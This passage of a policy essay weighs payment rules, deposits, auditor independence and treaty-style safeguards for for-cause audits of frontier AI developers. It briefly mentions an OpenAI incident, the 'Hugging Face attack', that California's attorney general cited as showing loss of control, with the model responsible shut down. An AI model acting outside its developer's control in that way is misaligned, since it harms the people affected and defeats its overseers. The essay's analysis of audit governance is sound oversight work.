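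Taking away the refund for poor cooperation would discourage a compliant developer from being slow or unhelpful, because it would have $2 million to lose. It would do much less to stop a developer from hiding something. Suppose a developer will be cleared under the pay-unless-cleared rule only if it hides a certain record. If the auditors notice that a record is missing but cannot tell what was in it, they take away a refund that the developer would not have received if it had handed the record over.

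| What the record shows | Cost of handing it over | Cost of hiding it, if caught | Charge needed if auditors catch half of such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough doubt to make the audit inconclusive | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| A breach | $3 million | $2 million | $6 million |

In both cases, the developer cannot lose by hiding the record, because at worst it pays the $2 million it would have owed anyway. To deter this, the charge has to exceed the audit bill, and by a wider margin if auditors rarely notice the concealment.

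A separate fine for obstruction would encourage cooperation better than a cost rule. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for ignoring an order is $1 million a day, so a week's refusal could cost more than either charge in the table. The EU's maximum fine for refusing access to a model is larger still. However, handing over most of the records but hiding one might not count as ignoring an order under the FRONTIER Act.

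Losing the whole refund seems too harsh a penalty for mere delay. A developer that makes five auditors wait four weeks wastes $400,000 of their time, and losing a $2 million refund would cost it five times as much. Once it had lost the refund, it would also have no further reason to hurry. A better rule would charge the developer for the time it wasted, whatever the auditors found, and let the audit's result decide who pays the rest of the bill.

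A daily charge for incomplete data would require someone to decide when the delay began. At OpenAI, the investigators received a nearly complete set of transcripts 17 days after the agreement. OpenAI had not refused to supply them earlier. Its staff were still working out what had happened, and the investigators praised their help. The charge would have penalised OpenAI for an unintentional gap. The regulator could avoid this by counting only from a specific written request and excusing a developer that could not reasonably have answered sooner.

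### When a refusal is legitimate

Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse an auditor's request. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators should receive any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should share with them. A cost rule could use the same test. An unexplained refusal would count as obstruction, and a neutral panel would decide whether an explained one was justified.

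Security is a common reason for withholding material from auditors. For example, an attacker could use the configuration of a sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests its agents. The developer can usually reduce that risk by controlling how the auditors see the material, such as by showing it on a company device and allowing no copies. Offering supervised access would not obstruct the audit, but a developer that refused even that should have to explain which risks supervision would not prevent.

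If a developer withholds trade secrets, the panel would need to ask whether the auditors need them. Auditors don't need to know a model's architecture to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, so withholding it should cost the developer nothing. If a question did depend on the architecture, the developer could ask for an auditor with no ties to its rivals, and for a ban on that auditor joining a rival soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues warn that very strict exclusions would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

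Developers should be able to keep legal advice confidential without any effect on the bill, since a company should not have to pay for using a legal right. They have reason to be careful, because documents shared with evaluators may become subject to compelled disclosure, as Charnock and colleagues note. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a developer should not be able to protect ordinary logs just by sending a copy to its lawyers.

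OpenAI's shutdown of the model mainly responsible for the attack is a harder case. It was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing the model. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, so it would have met that standard. A developer could therefore avoid a penalty by locking everyone out. The panel should instead ask whether the developer could have restored the model safely, under supervision and at a reasonable cost.

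Redacting the public report is less serious than refusing access, because auditors who have seen a record can use it even if the public cannot. A developer should be able to redact real secrets without losing its refund, as long as the auditors can say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. This should not extend to redactions that hide unfavourable findings, which SecureBio, for example, does not allow in its results. A developer that prolongs the drafting by attempting such redactions should pay for the extra rounds.

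A developer may be justified in withholding information that auditors need to answer a question, but someone still has to pay for their work on it. Suppose a $2 million audit covers four questions that cost $500,000 each. The auditors clear the developer on three but cannot answer the fourth because it withheld a trade secret. Under a pay-unless-cleared rule that charges by part, the developer would pay $500,000 if the panel accepted its reason for withholding the secret, and the full $2 million if it did not. Under a finding-based rule, the public would pay the $500,000 if the refusal was justified.

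Neither amount is likely to force a frontier developer to reveal a valuable secret. But a small developer might feel pressure to give up a secret it was entitled to keep, which is another reason to cap its share of the cost based on its revenue.

The appeals panel proposed earlier for disputes over the bill could also decide whether the developer obstructed the auditors, since its members would already have a duty to keep secrets. The auditors should not decide this themselves, because they could blame the developer for time they had wasted. The panel would have to rule within days, or a developer could delay the audit by disputing every request.

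## How the money reaches the auditor, and whether the auditor stays independent

An auditor may gain years of work by softening a finding to please the developer, but only a few days' fees by blaming the developer for wasted time. The incentive to soften matters most under rules where the findings determine whether the developer pays for the audit, because a softer finding can then spare the developer both that cost and the fine.

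A payment rule determines who bears the cost of an audit, but not who chooses the auditor or who hands over the money. Existing systems combine these decisions in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| FCA review, usual form | Firm | Firm, with the FCA's approval | Firm |
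| FCA review under the FCA's own contract | Firm | FCA | Presumably the FCA |
| Ofcom review, if Ofcom appoints the reviewer | Online service | Ofcom | Online service |
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |

In Illinois and in the usual FCA review, the company under examination chooses its reviewer. When the FCA or Ofcom chooses instead, the company still pays the full cost, but it can do much less to reward a lenient reviewer.

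### What a soft finding is worth

As an invented example, suppose an auditor makes $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $600,000 on average. If outsiders have a 5% chance of ever discovering that the auditor went easy, the penalty would have to reach $12 million to offset the financial incentive to do so. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000, according to Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

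The $600,000 comes from the developer's power to choose the auditor. If a regulator paid but the developer still chose, the auditor would still fear losing the client. Having the regulator choose would remove most of that fear even if the developer paid, although the developer could still pay late or dispute the invoice.

Evaluators of AI models also want access, which a developer can withhold no matter who pays them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The investigators at OpenAI, who charged nothing, had a similar worry about future invitations.

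A developer may face a for-cause audit only once in several years, so repeat for-cause work is worth little to an auditor. But the same firms also sell routine audits, and an IVO investigating an incident for $2 million may hope to win a yearly contract worth more than that. A law could bar the for-cause auditor from selling anything else to the developer for, say, three years before and after the audit.

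### Enron and the credit-rating agencies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts a standard warning from finance. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

The credit-rating agencies failed on a larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how safe each package was. Scholl writes that if someone at one agency thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The ratings stopped matching the risks, and government certification of the agencies did not prevent this. Scholl argues that leniency made business sense because any penalty would come about a decade later and would never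 be large enough to threaten the firm.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer ordered to obtain an ad hoc assessment could similarly shop around, and it would have good reason to prefer an IVO known for leniency. Naming the IVO in the order would prevent this.

These cases are better evidence that the danger is real than of how much payment contributes to it. Andersen's consulting income, its audit fees and Enron's freedom to replace it all gave it reasons to be lenient, so their effects are hard to separate. The same is true of the rating agencies, which were chosen by the banks and faced weak penalties for bad ratings. Andersen's customers did abandon it after its failure, but Scholl points out that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. A regulator with only a handful of IVOs would be just as reluctant to revoke a licence.

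### When the auditor's own payment depends on the finding

Few people defend fees that depend on the result. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid them for yearly audits. Apollo Research, an evaluator that charges for its work, refuses jobs on those terms, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). OpenAI's policy, set out in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), is that no payment to an outside assessor depends on the findings.

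A cost rule can recreate the same pressure without breaking the ban. Under a finding-based rule, for example, the auditor might bill the developer if it finds a breach and the regulator if it doesn't. Suppose the fee is $2 million either way, but the regulator pays in full within a month, while the developer disputes four invoices in ten and gets the fee halved each time (these figures are also invented). Finding a breach would then cost the auditor $400,000 on average.

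The pay-unless-cleared rule would add a similar penalty for an inconclusive result, so an auditor worried about cash flow would do best to clear the developer. But if the regulator has spent its budget for the year and the developer is rich and pays promptly, the auditor gets its money sooner by finding a breach.

To protect the auditor's independence, the same payer should pay it the same sum on the same date whatever it finds, and someone else should collect the money from the developer. HSE's inspectors, for example, receive a salary whether or not HSE bills the business.

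A fixed fee also gives the auditor a reason to stop early and report an inconclusive result, which is usually the cheapest one to reach. If an auditor on a fixed fee of $2 million has spent $1.2 million when the evidence gets difficult, it keeps the remaining $800,000 by stopping there. Under a pay-unless-cleared rule, the developer would then pay for an audit that its auditor had abandoned. Hourly billing removes that incentive but rewards the auditor for prolonging the work.

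### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

METR's funding has grown quickly. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). At about $640,000 each, $71 million would cover roughly 110 inquiries like the one at OpenAI. However, METR also has research to fund, and its donors decide whether to give again.

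METR accepts free computing, including about $400,000 in credits that it and Redwood Research used at OpenAI. Credits spent on an audit make nobody at METR richer. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, so an offended developer could withdraw computing that METR relies on for much more than a single audit. An audit order could guarantee the computing for that audit, but not for the rest of METR's work. METR could reduce this dependence by buying some of its research computing, which would be a better use of donations than it may seem.

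Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that donations do not secure independence either. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called something like "Carboniferous Giving" funded their evaluators. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks these connections may fail that test.

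His case is about structure and appearance, and he does not show that a donor ever changed a finding. The incentive is also weaker than the one a fee creates. A harsh report would reduce METR's funding this way only if it lowered the value of a donor's shares and the donor then gave less. Many donors give because they fear AI, so some might prefer harsh reports. A developer that had to pay for an audit because METR could not clear it might well raise that possible bias on appeal. Donor funding therefore gives both sides grounds to object, even if METR's work is impeccable.

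Not every nonprofit in the field limits its funding as METR does. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage described them as people "who know where the bodies are buried". That may be a good reason to want their support, but an organisation that ran for-cause audits would be safer refusing it, because an employee's shares could lose value if the audit went badly.

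### Evaluators that charge

Unlike METR, Apollo Research asks to be paid fair market value, arguing that a working evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. It refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It reserved board seats for directors who are independent of its funders and can put the mission first.

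Apollo still evaluates frontier developers, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so the two groups could overlap. If an Apollo team found that a developer's monitoring had failed, the developer might need to buy better monitoring, and Apollo would sell it. The published norms on grants and investments do not mention product sales. Andersen's consulting work for Enron is an uncomfortable precedent. A rule against selling other services to an audited developer would cover this case.

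Anthropic directly pays some of its embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC, Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Under a policy dating from November 2025, OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. If the policy also covers the four evaluators OpenAI took on a year later, METR presumably turned down the cash and Apollo presumably accepted it.

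An audit fee would be the smallest of several ties between the evaluator Goodfire and AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. If a friendly assessment raised the chance of a future sale at that price by one percentage point, it would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners, or 25 times the fee for a $2 million audit. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to auditing. A regulator choosing a for-cause auditor should still ask about possible mergers as well as contracts.

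### What the evaluators' own standard covers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

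Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists what the checklist misses, including recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about working for both at once. METR disclosed the talks separately, but the checklist did not require it to. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

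Disclosing a conflict of interest may be enough for a voluntary evaluation, because readers can give the conclusions less weight. But the findings of a for-cause audit may determine who pays a bill of millions of dollars, and the party that has to pay can't reduce the bill to account for the auditor's possible bias. An auditor who is negotiating for a job at the company should therefore leave the team rather than just disclose the conflict.

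"Control" is also a narrow test for financial ties. An auditor that earned 60% of its income from one developer might not be formally under that developer's control, but it could hardly afford to lose the contract. A limit on the share of income from one client would be clearer, but it is hard to meet in AI because there are so few clients. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers and each paid the same, each would supply 20% of its income, so the auditor could not meet a 15% limit. The limit becomes workable only if the money comes from somewhere other than the individual developer.

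### Can competition keep auditors honest?

Supporters of IVOs expect competing auditors to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the language in the FRONTIER Act. He agrees that evaluators that depend on the big labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff", and says government oversight is the safeguard, according to CNBC.

Scholl replies that developers will choose the quickest and cheapest IVO, so IVOs will do the minimum their licences require. He adds that customers may not push back. Someone buying a house wants strict fire codes, but a company buying an AI product may take light checks as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, because most of the harm from a failure might fall on other people.

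Assigning auditors at random would remove the reward for leniency. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. That objection is fair for routine audits, where IVOs would compete for customers every year, but it matters less for for-cause audits, which are too rare to drive much innovation. A regulator could also keep some competition by giving auditors a higher chance of selection if their past work held up when checked.

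Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund to select and pay assessors, so that developers would not choose or pay their auditors directly. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the average audit fees of large American companies. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period.

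The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar plan, in which a federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign the auditors neutrally. The fees would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. A for-cause system therefore needs compulsory contributions.

One drawback of pooling is that the audit bill does not help deter violations. A developer that breaks a rule pays no more into Koivula and Tlaie's fund than one that complies, so the effect on a violator is the same as if the public paid.

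### A deposit that the auditor never has to chase

A fund can protect the auditor and still charge the violator if the auditor's fee and the developer's bill pass through it separately. Neither proposal includes refunds, but the machinery could be quite simple:

1. Every developer above the size threshold keeps a deposit with the fund, say $2 million, before anything has gone wrong.
2. When a trigger occurs, the regulator orders the audit and sets the questions.
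3. The fund draws an auditor at random from the licensed firms with no conflict of interest. The developer can object to the draw only by pointing to a conflict.
4. The fund agrees a fixed fee for each stage of work and pays it when the auditor delivers that stage, whatever the findings.
5. The auditor reports a result for each question, and the regulator applies the payment rule.
6. The fund refunds whatever the developer does not owe, and the developer tops its deposit back up.

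If a legislature adopted only part of this design, the draw and the payment dates would do the most good. The deposit mainly protects the fund from developers that refuse to pay or run out of money.

In a hypothetical $2 million audit, four questions cost $500,000 each. The auditor clears the developer on two, finds a breach on one and cannot answer the fourth.

| Rule, charging by part | Auditor receives | Developer gets back | Left for the fund to cover |
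|---|---|---|---|
| Company-pays | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Pay-unless-cleared | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Finding-based | $2 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Public-pays | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The auditor receives the same fee under every payment rule, so the legislature can choose a rule for its effect on the developer without worrying about the auditor's income. This design is also consistent with the ban on fees that depend on the audit's result.

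By the time a refund is due, the fund has already spent the deposit on the auditor, so it needs another source of money. With four audits a year at $2 million each and half the total refunded, the fund would need $4 million a year. Split among five developers, that would be $800,000 each, a small fraction of what Koivula and Tlaie suggest for assessments of every kind. The government could pay instead, but the funding would then be argued over in each year's budget.

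The fund would save money if auditors cleared fewer developers, as would a regulator that paid refunds from its own budget. Selecting auditors at random would keep the fund's managers from favouring those who rarely clear anyone. The refunds could come from a separate account, with a levy that adjusts automatically at the end of the year. Rival developers would also save money whenever an auditor found a breach, so they should have no say in individual cases. Koivula and Tlaie want industry to advise the fund, and would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help start it. Industry can harmlessly advise on technical standards, but it would be risky to let it influence who investigates a competitor.

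The regulator should not choose the auditor either, because an auditor that hoped for the regulator's next appointment might find breaches to justify the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' plan also reflects a worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. An administration that disliked a developer could do a lot of damage by choosing its auditor.

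Fixed fees need to be adjustable, because a for-cause audit can outgrow its original plan, as the inquiry at OpenAI did. If a $2 million audit grew to $6 million, the deposit would fall $4 million short. The fund would have to advance the difference, and the regulator would have to recover the developer's share later. Before each added stage, the auditor should have to explain what evidence is missing, and someone who earns nothing from the extra work should approve the request. Otherwise, paying by the stage would reward the auditor for prolonging the audit, as paying by the hour does.

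The fund also needs to catch auditors who stop early. It could hire another firm to repeat one question in every fourth audit. At $500,000 per repeat, this would add an average of $125,000, or about 6%, to the cost of each audit. Any given answer would have a one in 16 chance of being checked. If an auditor that failed the check lost a place on the list worth $2 million in future profit, poor work on one question would cost it $125,000 on average. That is well below the $800,000 it might save by stopping early, so the fund would have to check more often or refuse to pay for stages the auditor had not properly finished.

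A deposit of $2 million would be trivial for OpenAI. For a smaller developer, the fund could accept a bank guarantee or tie the deposit to revenue.

The size of the list of licensed auditors may limit the design more than the money does. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and it already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a regulator had licensed six firms and four had recent contracts with the developer, only two would be left in the draw. The fund could relax the conflict rules, wait for a firm to become free, or keep a few firms on retainer that agree to do no voluntary work for frontier developers. Retainers would cost money even in years without incidents, but the retained auditors would have no reason to care whether a developer invited them back.

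## How the rule affects who orders audits, and how often

A random draw and a fixed fee can keep the auditor from caring who pays, but the regulator still decides whether to order an audit. If someone else pays, the regulator spends little more than the staff time needed to write the order. If the regulator pays, each audit leaves it less money for the next one.

### What an audit costs the regulator

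Suppose a regulator has evidence against three developers, and puts the chance that each broke a rule at 60%, 30% and 5%. Each audit costs $2 million, and auditors make mistakes at the same rates as in the main deterrence example. The table shows what the regulator should expect to pay for each audit.

| Chance of a violation | Company-pays | Pay-unless-cleared | Finding-based | Public-pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
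| 60% | $0 | $620,000 | $1.12 million | $2 million |
| 30% | $0 | $1.01 million | $1.51 million | $2 million |
| 5% | $0 | $1.34 million | $1.84 million | $2 million |

Suppose also that catching a violator is worth $5 million to the public, an invented figure that leaves out deterrence. Auditors catch 70% of the violators they audit, so the three audits are worth $2.1 million, $1.05 million and $175,000. Only the first is worth its cost. A regulator that compared these benefits with its own expected bill would order all three audits under the company-pays rule, two under the pay-unless-cleared rule, and one under the other two rules.

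A regulator that never pays also has little financial reason to limit an audit's scope. If the auditors offer to look at two more models for another $1 million, the regulator gains by agreeing even if it expects to learn almost nothing. But regulators have other reasons for restraint, such as having few staff to read the reports. The FCA does not bear the cost of skilled person reviews, yet it ordered only 31 in the year to March 2026.

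Under a public-pays rule, the regulator may have to ration audits. A regulator with $4 million a year can afford two audits, so if a third serious incident happens in October, the regulator has to wait until the next budget or order a smaller audit. Developers may notice that audits are less likely. In the main deterrence example, halving the audit rates would cut the deterrent under the public-pays rule from $275,000 to $137,500.

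Under the pay-unless-cleared rule, the regulator is more likely to pay for an audit when its case is weak, because the developer is more likely to be innocent and get a refund. This usefully discourages weakly supported audits when the suspected violation is minor. But it also discourages an audit when there is a 5% chance that a developer is hiding something terrible, which is harmful because the audit would be well worth the $2 million that the regulator would probably have to pay.

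The regulator could also avoid a refund by changing the questions. Suppose the auditors have cleared a developer on every question in a $2 million audit. If the regulator adds a $200,000 question that nobody can answer, the audit as a whole becomes inconclusive and the developer owes $2.2 million. An honest auditor could not prevent this, because the regulator sets the scope. Charging for each part separately would limit the developer's bill to $200,000.

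### Complaints from rivals and campaigners

Under a company-pays rule, a company can complain to the regulator to impose costs on a competitor. If a complaint takes $20,000 of a lawyer's time and one in ten leads to a $2 million audit (these figures are also invented), each complaint costs the competitor $200,000 on average. A frontier developer would hardly notice that cost, but it would notice if the audit delayed a release. Changing who pays would therefore remove only the smaller part of a rival's motive.

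Campaigners are more likely to want the audit itself, or the publicity. They may well be right about the developer, but they can't access the records that would prove it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and the use of radioactive materials. The law requires it to charge fees for work that benefits an identifiable recipient, including inspections, according to the NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). Power reactor owners pay the full cost of routine and non-routine inspections, but the eCFR's *Schedule of Fees* exempts non-routine inspections that result from "third-party allegations". For companies that hold materials licences, it also exempts inspections that result from the work of the NRC's Office of Investigations.

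This exemption depends on where the suspicion came from, not on what the inspectors find, so a plant owes nothing for the inspection even if the allegation is true. The NRC presumably recovers the cost from licensees' annual fees. Complaints cannot add to a plant's inspection bill, and a plant cannot blame an employee who complained for the cost.

An AI law could copy this exemption for audits that start with a complaint and lose little deterrence. Suppose complaints start a quarter of the audits of violators and half of the audits of compliant developers. Exempting those audits from the company-pays rule would lower the deterrent from $875,000 to $775,000 and halve the compliant developer's expected bill from $200,000 to $100,000.

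The drawback is that a developer whose employee exposed a failure would get a free audit, while one that reported the same failure itself would pay. A legislature that adopted the exemption should also waive the bill for developers that report themselves. Alternatively, when an audit starts with a complaint, the legislature could make the developer pay only if the audit finds it at fault.

### Inspections that states request of each other

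In arms control, a state's accusers can also be its rivals. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for similar on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force.

Both treaties have been models for AI proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs and use challenge inspections to look for hidden ones. An Executive Council, made up at first of the US and China, would run the treaty.

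| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear test ban | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring system or a state's own technical monitoring | "Credible information" |
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 Council votes, within 96 hours | Every Council member must agree |
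| Limit on number | None in Article IX | One at a time in any state | 20 a year in any country |
| Cost of an abusive request | Council considers charging the requesting state | Council may charge the requesting state for preparations | No rule |

The chemical weapons treaty makes it easy to start an inspection. After the inspectors report, the Council considers separately whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether the requesting state should bear any of the cost. A state that requests an inspection in good faith therefore owes nothing, even if its suspicion was wrong.

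The test-ban treaty puts more of the scrutiny before the inspection. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council, according to *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty by the Federation of American Scientists.

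Neither penalty has much of a record. No state had requested a challenge inspection over chemical weapons before April 2018, when a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The risk of having to pay for one probably did not deter the coalition, since airstrikes cost far more.

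The articles on inspections, governance and disputes in Scher and colleagues' draft do not assign the cost of a challenge inspection or set a penalty for an abusive request. Council members would fund the regular budget, so the US and China would presumably pay for the inspectors at first. Any other member could request an inspection without paying for it, but the US and China would both have to approve it.

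That arrangement is closest to a public-pays rule and would probably produce too few inspections. Either country could block an inspection of its own sites, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty neither the accuser nor the accused votes. The annual limit of 20 inspections would do more to protect smaller countries. If an inspection cost $5 million (an invented figure), a hostile Council could spend at most $100 million a year inspecting any one of them.

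### Cost control when the company pays

The US Justice Department has long required some companies that settle criminal cases to hire and pay an independent compliance monitor, who checks that they keep their promises. Unlike a for-cause auditor, a monitor starts work after the case is settled, but prosecutors face the same temptation to order work that someone else pays for.

The commodities trader Glencore had to pay for its monitors and their teams, and fees in comparable cases have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Swissinfo. It quotes a lawyer who says companies sometimes consider a monitor at least as burdensome as the fine. A $200 million monitorship would cost as much as a hundred of the $2 million audits in the earlier examples.

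Companies had complained for years about the overall cost of monitors. Warin and Diamant recount that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this concern in November 2009. In Crowell & Moring's *Corporate Monitors*, a lawyer at the firm advised companies to negotiate the terms early, for example by asking for a projection of costs, to avoid "runaway financial cost or scope issues".

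In May 2025 the department made such limits standard. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's expected benefits against its cost and the disruption to the business, and never to impose one as a punishment. They must also consider whether another regulator can provide the oversight. The head of the Criminal Division must approve each monitor.

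The memo then controls spending in several ways:

- Each settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rates.
- The monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with its first work plan, including the number of staff and the hours it expects to need.
- Before each phase, the monitor must update its estimate, and prosecutors must approve it.
- The monitor cannot collect more than the approved amount unless prosecutors agree in writing that the extra work is necessary.
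- The total cost must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits, and its size and risk.

The budget matters more than the cap on hourly rates. Ten people working 40 hours a week at a capped $600 an hour (an invented rate) cost $240,000 a week, so a job that takes 20 weeks instead of 10 costs an extra $2.4 million without anyone exceeding the cap.

The proportionality requirement would need to change for AI. Prosecutors can compare a monitor's cost with a known crime and fine, but a regulator ordering a for-cause audit does not yet know what happened, and the fine may be tiny compared with the possible harm. If an Illinois regulator had to keep an audit's cost in proportion to a $1 million maximum fine, it might never be able to order a $2 million audit. The regulator should instead compare the cost with the harm it suspects.

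The memo is also only internal guidance, and says it creates no rights for the companies concerned. A company whose monitor overspends can complain to the prosecutors but cannot sue under the memo. A statute would protect an AI developer better.

Efforts to control costs can also lead officials not to order the work at all. Galeotti's *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025), a companion memo, announced a review of every existing monitorship. Six months later, prosecutors had ended some early and kept others, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* (2025).

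In March 2026 the department went further with a new policy for almost all corporate crime. Under it, the department can offer a settlement without a monitor to companies that cooperate and fix the problem but narrowly miss the conditions for avoiding prosecution (National Law Review, *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, 2026). Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026), in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, read the policy as reserving monitors for limited circumstances.

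New monitors may already have been rare before the May 2025 memo, so the memo may not explain much of the decline. In July 2025, *Monitorships*, the Department of Justice's list covering its fraud prosecutors, showed five appointments from 2022 and one from 2025.

### What an order for an AI audit would need

An AI law could require the regulator to write down its cause before ordering an audit. The chemical weapons treaty is a good model. A request under the treaty must include the provisions that the state may have broken, the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion, according to the annex text published by the Federation of American Scientists. An audit order could include the same details and list the questions for the auditors. A confirmed incident would be enough cause on its own, while a complaint would need independent support, such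 as a log or a second witness.

The developer should have a short time to answer an allegation before an audit. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run it, an accused state has 72 hours to respond to a request for clarification, while preparations for the inspection continue. An AI developer could disprove a baseless allegation in that time and avoid the audit. The regulator would first have to order the developer to preserve its logs, or the developer could use the 72 hours to delete them.

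The regulator should also check whether someone can already answer the question. If METR's staff inside Anthropic could answer it from records they have already seen, hiring a new team would waste money, unless the complaint were about METR's own work.

The budget should follow the Justice Department's method. A checkpoint like the one in the test-ban treaty would also be useful. Under that treaty, inspectors must report progress within 25 days, and a majority of the treaty's Executive Council can then stop the inspection.

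A cap on the developer's share would protect the developer from an audit that keeps growing and make the regulator more careful. If the developer pays at most $3 million and the regulator covers the rest, the regulator has to decide whether a fourth million is worth spending. Below the cap, the regulator could pay a tenth of every bill, whatever the audit finds. Its share of a $2 million audit would be $200,000, which would discourage it from ordering audits in the weakest cases. A $2 million budget would still cover ten such audits, compared with one if the regulator paid the full bill.

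A developer also needs a way to challenge the order itself. The appeals panel proposed for disputes over the bill could review the written cause within a few days while the auditors secured the evidence. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council's discussions cannot delay an inspection, and the same rule here would stop a developer from using the review to delay the audit. If the panel found no adequate cause, the audit would end and the regulator would pay for the work so far. That would also limit an official who repeatedly ordered audits of a company the government disliked.

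Penalties for complaints are the hardest part to get right. If complainants had to pay whenever the auditors cleared the developer, an employee who was 60% sure of a violation would face a 31% chance of a $2 million bill, and would almost certainly keep quiet. The penalty should therefore depend on whether the complainant was dishonest, not on the audit's result, as it does in the treaties.

Even then, panels make mistakes. If an honest complainant had a 1% chance of being judged dishonest, the expected cost would be $20,000, which a rival developer could ignore but an employee could not. The only complainants who should have to pay for the audit are the developer's competitors and people acting for them, and only if the panel finds that they knew the allegation was false or deliberately left out facts that disproved it.

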